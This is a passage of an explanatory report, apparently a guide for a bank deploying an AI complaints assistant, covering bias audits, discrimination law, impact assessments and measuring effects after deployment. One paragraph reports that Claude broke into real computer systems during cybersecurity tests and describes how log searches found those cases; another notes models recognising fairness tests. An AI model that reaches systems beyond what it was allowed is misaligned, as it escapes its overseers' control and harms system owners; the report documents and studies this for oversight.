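When the researchers told GPT-4o, which they used as the judge, which answer had gone to which group, it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the group labels. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. GPT-4o's ratings then correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only at 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The low rates of harmful stereotypes for race are therefore less certain than those for gender.

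In GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were also about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as when it came from a profile. The bank should put the test name everywhere the deployed assistant would find a customer's name, which may include the customer's record as well as the letter.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study on the same private conversations, and the models are now several generations old. A low rate of stereotypes is also weak evidence that refunds are equal, because the assistant in the bank's example could write equally respectful letters to both groups and still offer one of them fewer refunds.

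### Models that pass direct tests of prejudice

Models can give unprejudiced answers to direct questions and still show bias in indirect tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which did well on standard benchmarks. When questions invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said 98% of the time that the information was insufficient.

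Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 and seven other models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each word. The bias score is the share of one group's labels that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

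In a further test, the models invented two people and assigned them to roles. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports less bias when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. This is somewhat reassuring for complaint replies, which the assistant writes one at a time, but less so for the team leader who wants it to rank complaints by urgency, because ranking compares customers directly.

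The evidence that word associations lead to unfair decisions is weaker. When GPT-4's association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 labelled the words and made the decision in the same prompt, so the labelling may have influenced the decision that followed.

The scores also depend on the model's settings. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning lowered the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1, but barely changed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. This is another reason to test the assistant with the settings it uses for real letters. The bank will also learn more from the letters themselves than from word lists.

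### Audits of hiring, lending and care

Recent hiring audits have found that some models favour distinctively White names and others favour distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants for real US job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, selected applicants with White names for callbacks 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. Only one model dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of a general reversal between generations. But it is good evidence that a result for one model doesn't transfer to the next. For example, GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black names, while the later GPT-5.4 mini favoured neither group.

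In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Because they pooled the five models, a small gap in one of them could disappear in the average, so this result doesn't contradict the hiring audit.

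They also checked whether their test could detect bias. When they planted a disparity of 0.5 positions in the triage rankings, the test recovered 0.48. When they planted one of 0.1, the estimate was 0.08, but the result was also compatible with no disparity. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid. They couldn't rule out a penalty that large in lending, so their result doesn't show that a bank's system is free of bias. The bank could check its own test by having software remove the refund from 5% of the replies to second names and seeing whether the test detects the gap.

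Testing is difficult partly because models can often identify a test. When shown identical applications side by side under different names, the five models ranked them equal every time, and they usually described the request as a fairness test when asked its purpose. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence about the effect of race. Submitting each application in a separate request, with a realistic letter, avoids this problem. It also avoids order effects. The models favoured whichever candidate came first, by about as much as any effect of race that the study measured.

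Rickman's audit is closer to the bank's case summaries. He took notes on the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a London council, made a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarise both. Llama 3 treated the versions alike. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and called men's medical histories "complex" more often. In one pair, it wrote that the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications".

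Gemma's summaries of women's notes also scored as more positive in tone. A bank that tested only tone might have concluded that Gemma favoured women, when it was leaving out their illnesses. Rickman rejected a third tool for scoring tone because it gave different scores to identical notes about men and women. Gemma and Llama 3 were both small models from 2024, and the study didn't measure whether anyone received less care, but it does show that two models released in the same year can behave very differently on the same task.

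### Whether anyone can measure bias in free text

Relins and Birks argue that bias in free text cannot be broken down by group. They worry that a model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". They say that finding such patterns takes "careful qualitative analysis rather than statistical comparison", which may be impractical for thousands of outputs and would describe only one version of the model.

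The claim is wrong for the bank's refunds. Every customer in the test was due a refund, so the table shows an error rate for each group, 4% for the first set of names and 7% for the second. The assistant's output is free text, but whether it offers a refund is a factual question.

The claim is stronger for descriptions, although Rickman counted words and found a pattern much like the one that worries Relins and Birks. He had to read pairs of summaries to learn that the ones with more positive language left out illnesses. But he could use the statistics to choose which pairs to read, which makes close reading practical for far more text than anyone could read in full.

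The limits of pairing are more relevant to Relins and Birks's concerns about policing than to the bank's letters. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation. He also excluded notes longer than 500 words. A police force using the same method would have to exclude many of the reports in which unequal treatment could do the most harm, and specialists would need to read those reports instead.

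As Relins and Birks point out, each result describes one version of a model. This is less of a problem for a paired test than for a qualitative study, because most of the work is in preparing the letters and the scoring, and the bank can reuse both when the model changes.

### What discrimination law still requires

Discrimination law applies to what an organisation does, whichever technology it uses. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. For decades, regulators also used it against disparate impact, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* describes as harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.)

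The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended that approach with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

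The two kinds of test support different legal claims. A gap in how the assistant replies to different names suggests that it treats people differently because of who they appear to be, which remains unlawful if the difference is based on race. It is less clear how a court would establish intent if nobody at the bank meant this to happen. A bank that knows about the gap and keeps using the assistant would be in a worse position than one that didn't know. Poor replies to people who write in a second language look more like disparate impact, which federal agencies no longer pursue under this act.

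The bank still can't ignore disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the rule in October. Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging in court, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

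Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination and requires public bodies to consider equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached that duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that it was. A force that uses a general-purpose model to summarise reports has the same duty, even though a test for bias is harder to design.

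### Repeating the test after a model change

The bank should repeat its paired test whenever the model, the instructions or the refund policy changes. It can keep the complaints, the names and the scoring rules the same, and run the old and new versions of the assistant side by side if the supplier still offers both. It should also withhold some complaints from the developers, as in the release test.

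The number of pairs determines how small a gap the bank can detect. If 9% of pairs disagree, as in the example, about 800 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 points, and about 7,000 give the same chance of detecting a gap of 1 point. A test that finds no significant gap therefore doesn't establish equal treatment. Even if the 90 disagreements in a test of 1,000 pairs split evenly, the true gap could be almost 2 points in either direction. The bank should decide beforehand how large a gap it would accept, and run enough pairs to rule out a larger one.

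Comparing two versions of the model takes even more pairs than testing one. If the gap falls from 3 points to 1 after an update, the improvement could easily be chance, because each figure is uncertain by almost 2 points. The bank should run more pairs before claiming that the new version is fairer.

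## Assessing effects on people before deployment

A paired test can show that customers with certain names miss more refunds, but not how missing a refund affects them. An impact assessment is a documented study of who a system may affect, how and how severely, and what the organisation will do about it. The bank writes the assessment before launch, so some of it has to be based on estimates.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers that a study of a generative model's effects on people should cover. At the capability layer, evaluators test the system by itself, for instance by counting its factual errors. At the human interaction layer, they study who uses it, for what purpose, and whether its errors mislead anyone. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on institutions and society, such as a loss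 of trust in shared media.

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this approach from safety engineering. Engineers used to examine each part of a system separately and treat the combined results as a full safety evaluation. That suits a constrained industrial process, but it fails where people and software interact freely, because harm can arise even when every part works. A capability test therefore gives only an early warning of harm. The bank's release test belongs to the capability layer and its planted drafts to the human interaction layer. However, the drafts measure only what complaint handlers do, and nobody has yet studied what customers do with an incorrect letter.

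Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, provide a list of effects to look for, which began with workshops of experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. Evaluators can examine seven kinds of impact in a model that has no fixed use, including stereotypes, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of people who moderate content. Five more depend on the social setting:

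- trustworthiness and autonomy
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority
- labour and creativity
- ecosystem and environment

### Tracing one wrong deadline

Impact assessment methods follow much the same order. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers, starts with planning, scoping and identifying risks, then covers analysing and managing them.

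The bank first describes the assistant's use. Its register already records what the assistant may do and who may use it, so the assessment adds what happens before and after a reply is sent. Suppose a handler has about two minutes to review each draft, 2,000 of the month's 10,000 replies reject the complaint, and a customer who disagrees has six months to go to the ombudsman.

The next step is to list the people affected. Customers don't use the assistant, so a list of its users would leave out everyone whose money is at stake. The list should also include joint account holders, relatives who complain on someone's behalf, the handlers and the ombudsman's staff. Solaiman and colleagues' categories add people further removed from the assistant's use, such as the workers who moderated content for the supplier.

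The bank then traces how an output could reach these people. One path runs like this:

1. A customer complains about $1,200 in overdraft fees, and the bank refuses to refund them.
2. The assistant writes that she has twelve months to go to the ombudsman, although she has six.
3. The judge model passes the draft because nobody gave it the ombudsman's rules.
4. The handler checks the fees but not the deadline, which looks like standard text.
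5. The customer decides to collect her old bank statements first, and applies in the eighth month.
6. The ombudsman rejects her case because it is late.

Writing out the steps that lead to the harm is more useful than recording a risk of "inaccurate information", because the bank could prevent the harm at any step.

To judge how much this path matters, the bank considers severity, scale, likelihood and reversibility. The loss is severe for the customer, and she can't regain her right of appeal. The likelihood is harder to judge. Even if the release test finds no errors of this kind, the true rate could be 1%, or 20 of the 2,000 refusals. If the automated checks and the handlers stop 56% of these, as they do for errors in general, about nine go out each month. Suppose one in ten of the customers who receive them would have gone to the ombudsman. About eleven people a year lose their appeal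 if all of those customers wait too long, and about one does if only a tenth of them wait too long.

Averaging these judgements into a single score can hide a serious effect. If one right gets the worst rating of 4 and five others get a 1, the average is 1.5. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the European Commission's method for EU-funded researchers avoids this by rating likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, with no numeric scores or averaging. But the bank still needs rough counts, because a verbal rating can't distinguish one lost appeal a year from eleven.

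Consultation can correct both the list and the ratings. The bank might talk to its handlers, the ombudsman's staff, a debt charity and customers who have missed the deadline. A debt adviser could point out that many clients take "final response" to mean they have no further options. That would change what the bank counts as harm, because a customer can lose her chance to appeal even when the letter states the deadline correctly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Position* for involving outsiders early. They treat evaluating generative AI as a social science measurement problem, in which people with different perspectives should help define the concepts.

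The bank can now choose its safeguards. Besides inserting the approved wording on deadlines, software could block any other mention of a time limit, so that the assistant can't add "there is no hurry" later in the letter. The bank could also promise that if a letter still gives the wrong date, it will pay what the ombudsman would probably have awarded. This would restore most of the money, though not the right of appeal.

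### Effects that no single letter shows

An assessment of the default score could stop about here, because the score has one use and one main way to cause harm. For a general-purpose assistant, the bank has to look beyond the planned use. It can't list every future use, but it can ask the sixty handlers what they would like to try next and assess the most likely uses. It should also consider misuse by its own staff. For example, a manager who wants fewer appeals could ask the assistant to make refusals sound more final.

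Some effects fall on third parties. A letter to one holder of a joint account might reveal the new address of the other, who never complained and may have moved to get away from the recipient. The bank can prevent this by removing addresses from the records that the assistant reads.

Other effects develop slowly. Handlers who only edit drafts get little practice at deciding complaints, and new colleagues may never learn the refund policy well enough to notice a missing refund. The assessment almost certainly lists the handlers' review as a safeguard, so the assistant may gradually weaken a protection its approval depends on. The bank could have each handler settle ten complaints a month without the assistant and see whether the results get worse over time.

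Very small effects can also matter more than errors if they occur in thousands of letters. Suppose the assistant's refusals are slightly more persuasive than the ones staff used to write, and the share of refused customers who go to the ombudsman falls from 10% to 9%. A reviewer could read all of those letters without finding a mistake, but there would be 20 fewer appeals a month, or 240 a year. If the ombudsman would have upheld a third of them, 80 people a year miss an award, compared with at most eleven who lose an appeal because of a wrong deadline.

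If many banks use the same model, the ombudsman's caseload may shrink everywhere at once, which could look as though the banks were treating customers better. Weidinger and colleagues created their systemic layer for effects like this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label data for language models, cites political polarisation as another effect that emerges only at scale.

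### The completed assessment

A short version for the draft replies might look like this:

| Effect | Who bears it | Likelihood and scale | Can the bank undo it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline for the ombudsman | Customers whose complaints the bank refuses | One to eleven lost appeals a year | Only with money | Software inserts the deadline and blocks other time limits |
| Refusals discourage appeals | The same customers | Unknown; 240 fewer appeals a year if the share falls by one point | Rarely, because nobody knows who gave up | The right to appeal appears in the first paragraph; the bank tracks the share who appeal |
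| A letter reveals an address | Joint account holders | Rare, but possibly dangerous | No | The assistant can't read addresses |
| Handlers lose skill | Handlers, and later customers | Likely over several years | Yes, with training | Ten complaints a month without the assistant |

The table leaves out the benefits, which the committee also needs to consider. If staff got 4% of their own letters wrong, the bank would send 400 wrong replies a month without the assistant and 88 with it, which is a strong argument for going ahead. But the assistant could reduce the total number of errors and still increase the most serious kind. For example, staff may have copied the paragraph about the ombudsman from a printed template for years without an error. The committee should therefore compare the two processes for each effect as well as overall.

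The committee can approve the use, attach conditions, allow a limited trial or refuse. Refusal has to be a real option, since Solaiman and colleagues warn that an evaluation can't justify an application that violates people's rights. In this case the committee might approve the draft replies for three months, provided the deadline software works before the first letter goes out. It would review the assessment then, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the ombudsman changes the rules or a team proposes a new use.

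### Four instruments compared

The bank could follow these steps voluntarily, but governments require some organisations to carry out an assessment. The main instruments differ in what triggers the requirement and who sees the result.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it asks for | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision | Answers to 106 questions, which produce one of four impact levels | The public |
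| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | The organisation's own choice | Effects on individuals and societies, including those of foreseeable applications | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Certain deployers start to use a high-risk system | Six descriptions, covering the use, the people affected, the risks and the response | The national market surveillance authority |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency uses AI output as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety | Purpose, benefits, data, impacts, costs, independent review and a signature | Officials; the public sees summaries of waivers |

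The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is the most mechanical of the four. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score determines which of four levels the project is assigned, and higher levels have stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final version. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, an update in June 2025 added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

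ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2025), and no regulator receives their assessments. It suits a bank better because it doesn't depend on a government decision. The British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (BSI, 2025), includes a classification of harms and benefits and a template for the assessment.

Article 27 is the only one of the four that obliges banks to act. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. They must describe:

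- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for these systems, so the duty starts on 2 December 2027. Under the same law, if the bank puts its default score into service in November 2027, before the duty starts, it needs no assessment under Article 27 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026, with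 comments open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version.

In the US, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to compare the AI with their existing process and to consider the effects of not using it. A reviewer who wasn't involved in developing the AI must comment, and a named official must then sign to accept the risk. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, but a limited pilot can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and universities. That shared origin helps explain why a Republican administration kept a set of minimum practices.

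### An assistant that makes no decision

Three of the four instruments apply only to certain categories of decision or system, and a general-purpose assistant often falls outside them. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing firms, notes that the EU rules treat AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank's default score needs an assessment. The complaints assistant needs none because it doesn't assess anyone's credit, although the bank knows much less about how the assistant's letters affect customers. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that, from August 2026, banks have a separate duty to tell customers about their use of chatbots. Telling customers may make them more careful, but the bank still doesn't have to find out how the assistant affects them.

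The Canadian and US federal rules don't apply to private banks, but suppose a government benefits office used the same assistant. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers a system that summarises a client's file for an officer who decides on eligibility, even though the officer makes the final decision. It would therefore cover the case summaries that the bank at first considered routine. The guide excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites. Yet if the chatbot sends a disabled man to the page for the wrong benefit, he may never apply for the right one, and could lose months of payments without any official making a decision about him.

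The guide also lists "drafting documents" among activities outside the rules, as an example of an action that doesn't affect anyone's rights or interests. Officials could argue that a letter with the wrong deadline does affect them, but if they are busy they will probably see the word "drafting" and assume the rules don't apply. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) also refers departments to a separate guide on generative AI, so they would still get some advice about such an assistant, but they might not assess it.

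In the US, the phrase "principal basis" creates the gap. An official at the benefits office decides the complaint and the assistant only writes the letter, so its output is arguably not the principal basis for anything. OMB clearly recognises the problem, since the memorandum's section on risk includes cases where AI merely informs a decision and cases where it isn't apparent that anyone made a decision. But that section doesn't determine which uses need an assessment.

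The bank could avoid the gap by instead requiring a short assessment whenever someone outside the team will rely on an output, or whenever the output enters a record about a person. This would cover the draft replies, the case summaries and the chatbot that directs people to websites, but also thousands of harmless letters. Most of these assessments should therefore take an hour, with the full procedure reserved for the top risk tier.

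### Form-filling, guesswork and self-assessment

Critics object that assessments turn into form-filling, and Canada's scoring gives this objection some support. Suppose a project scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it on Level III. The department then realises it doesn't know the answers to questions worth 20 of those points, perhaps because the supplier won't disclose them. The instructions tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option for an unknown answer, so its score falls to 75 points, or 44%, and the project drops to Level II. This matters particularly for general-purpose models because deployers know so little about them. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would make departments press their suppliers for information.

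The mitigation points have a similar weakness. A department needs 60 of them to get the 15% deduction, and it can earn 65 without any for consultation. The deduction reduces the original 95 points to 81, or 48%, which is also Level II.

In Europe, the concern is that the data protection assessment will replace the broader one. Article 27 lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment where it already covers the same ground. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could narrow the study to data protection risks. Such a study could miss the harm in the wrong deadline example, where the bank used the customer's data lawfully and kept it secure, but she still lost her appeal. Even so, forms save small organisations from inventing a method and make it harder to skip a question. A form that asks the author to trace at least one harm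 from output to person, as the bank did, would be harder to complete without thinking.

Another objection is that assessments are speculative, as the bank's range of one to eleven lost appeals a year shows. The effect of persuasive refusals is even less certain, and no study before launch could settle it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in appeals from 10% to 9%, the bank would need to follow about 13,500 refused customers for each kind of letter. Across all the letters, that is more than a year of refusals.

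But a decision may not depend on the exact figure. Having software insert the correct deadline is worthwhile whether it saves one appeal a year or eleven. If the decision depends on a guess, the bank can record the guess and check it after measuring the actual effects. The objection is strongest for distant effects on society, where a long list of possibilities may give the committee no reason to choose differently.

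The most serious criticism is that the organisation that wants the system assesses it. Solaiman and colleagues observe that developers and deployers often rely on evaluations built within the same company. The bank has a conflict of interest, because every discouraged appeal saves it money. An independent reviewer, such as the one M-25-21 requires, helps only partly, because the reviewer works for the same agency. Canada can bring in outsiders through peer review, and the Government of Canada (2025) has published a guide to the procedures and roles involved. Publishing an assessment lets anyone object to it, and a court can intervene too. In the 2020 case about South Wales Police's facial recognition, the Court of Appeal also found the force's data protection assessment deficient, because the force had wrongly assumed that the system didn't infringe people's right to privacy.

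Outsiders have difficulty telling whether assessments change decisions. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) found that agencies including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had used the Canadian process, and that its designers had repeatedly revised it. Revisions to the questionnaire are not evidence that any assessed system changed. Canadian departments complete the assessment twice, and comparing the two versions could show what they altered in between, but they only have to publish the final one. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers, but not their assessments. Article 27 can't provide evidence before December 2027.

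The bank can collect this evidence itself by recording what it changed, delayed or refused as a result of each assessment. US supervisors once looked for the same kind of record to judge whether a bank's validators had any influence. For the complaints assistant, the first entry would be the software that inserts the ombudsman's deadline.

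## Measuring effects after deployment

Once the assistant is answering real complaints, the bank can start replacing the guesses in its impact assessment with measurements. Three kinds of measurement are easy to confuse: usage (how much people use a system), quality (how good its outputs are), and effect (what changes because people use it). The bank might find that handlers use the assistant for 92% of replies and that 0.9% of the letters they send are materially wrong. It couldn't tell from either figure whether more customers now get the refunds they are owed.

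### More code than software

Programming is the best-measured example of how much AI's effect can differ from one stage of work to the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It estimated how developers' output changed after they adopted AI tools, at each stage from writing a line of code to releasing a finished product.

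| Measure | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could therefore report a seventeenfold gain, a 180% gain or a 30% gain from the same tools, depending on what it counted. The 30% figure covers only tools that complete code or work alongside a programmer. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly.

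Releases only measure output, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose to varying degrees, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them, and the data can't show which. This part of the study is also weaker evidence about AI, because it follows whole marketplaces over time and doesn't compare developers who use AI with developers who don't.

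Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate that human effort and AI output substitute poorly for each other, so even unlimited code would bring only a limited increase in releases. The bank has the same constraint. Handlers spend half their time thinking through complaints, so an assistant that writes instantly can at most double the number they answer.

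### Six sources of evidence

The bank can learn about the assistant's effects from several places, each of which leaves some people out.

| Source | What the bank can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What the assistant wrote or did | What happened after the letter left the bank |
| Handlers' edits | Which errors handlers noticed | Errors they accepted |
| Complaints and appeals | Harm that customers recognised and contested | Customers who believed a wrong letter |
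| Follow-up with customers | What people did and what it cost them | People who don't respond |
| Incident reports | Serious or unusual events | Events that nobody recognised as incidents |
| Outside audits | Faults that insiders overlooked or preferred to ignore | Whatever the auditors have no access to |

Even a complete log helps only if someone searches the right part of it. By late July 2026 Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search, which used AI agents, missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found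 the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Few deployers could afford a search on that scale, but a bank can at least record which logs a search covered, so that nobody takes an empty result as proof that there were no incidents.

People may also read a log too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

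Handlers' edits are easy to collect but ambiguous. If handlers changed 40% of drafts in the first month and 20% in the fourth, the drafts may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped reading them closely. The drafts the bank plants to test its reviewers can help distinguish between these explanations.

Complaints undercount harm most severely when the reply persuades the customer that she has no case. The bank sends 88 materially wrong replies a month. If one recipient in twenty complains, the bank hears of about four. If the number of wrong replies doubled, it would hear of about nine, and a manager could easily attribute the increase to chance.

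Following up with customers is the only direct way to learn what they did with a letter, but telephoning them at random is inefficient because fewer than one letter in a hundred is wrong. Reviewers should instead grade a random sample of letters already sent and contact the customers whose letters contained errors. A monthly sample of 1,000 letters would include about nine with errors. After nine months the bank would have identified about 80 affected customers, enough to estimate the share who acted on the error to within 10 percentage points if all of them responded. The bank should correct each error as soon as it finds it, even though this changes what the customer does next, and the study can record what the customer did before the correction.

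An outside audit can find problems that an organisation is reluctant to look for. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 variants of AI models from several companies, based on over 50,000 conversations with simulated users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but some still struggled when the subject came up in fiction or roleplay. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated ones more realistic. Because the users were simulated, the audit could measure the quality of the models' responses but not their effect on people after the conversation.

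Auditors can also test whether a safeguard works all the way through to the person it is meant to help. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published in October 2026, covers a report on this kind of failure. OpenAI also released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, but usage figures can't show whether a warning reached a parent. The bank could run a similar test by sending a letter from an invented customer in serious trouble and checking whether a colleague telephones her.

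### Studying conversations in aggregate

A supplier has far more conversations than a bank has letters, and many of them are private. Anthropic's answer, which it described in 2024, is a system called Clio that lets analysts see patterns in the use of Claude without reading the conversations themselves. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and notes a few attributes, such as the topic and the language. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
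2. Software turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups the notes that lie near one another.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that might identify someone.
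6. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts browse the result.

If thousands of people ask Claude for help with disputed bank charges, an analyst might see a group called "writing complaints about bank fees", but not an individual user's letter about a $35 late fee. Anthropic has since used this method of grouping conversations for its Economic Index, which sorts them by the kind of work they involve.

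The privacy of this process depends on models following instructions and on checks that might miss something. Google researchers proposed a stricter successor, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what the analyst sees. In the simplest version, for any possible published result:

Probability of the result with a given record ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the result without it

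A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more random noise, which makes the groups less precise.

Both approaches are better for studying common uses than rare harms. A minimum group size protects the privacy of a person with an unusual problem by leaving that problem out of the results. Analysts also can't connect a group to particular people, so they can't compensate anyone in it. A bank that may owe customers money therefore also needs a way for a few authorised staff to trace an incorrect letter to its recipient. Under either approach, the conversations don't show what people did afterwards.

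### A small share of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of severe distress, along with *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), its account of a change to the default model. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted these shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. By September 2026, ChatGPT had passed one billion users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column below applies the 2025 shares to that number, although the true shares may have changed along with the models and their users.

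| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People among 800 million | People among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

How common a problem appears also depends on whether it is measured per message or per user. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages contain signs of psychosis or mania, a seventh of the share of users who show such signs. Both figures can be right, since a person in distress may also write about many other things in the same week.

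False alarms can distort shares this small even more than they distort the bank's flag rate. If software that looks for signs of psychosis wrongly flagged 0.07% of users, it would report that rate even if nobody was ill. Such software could also miss hundreds of thousands of people who are ill.

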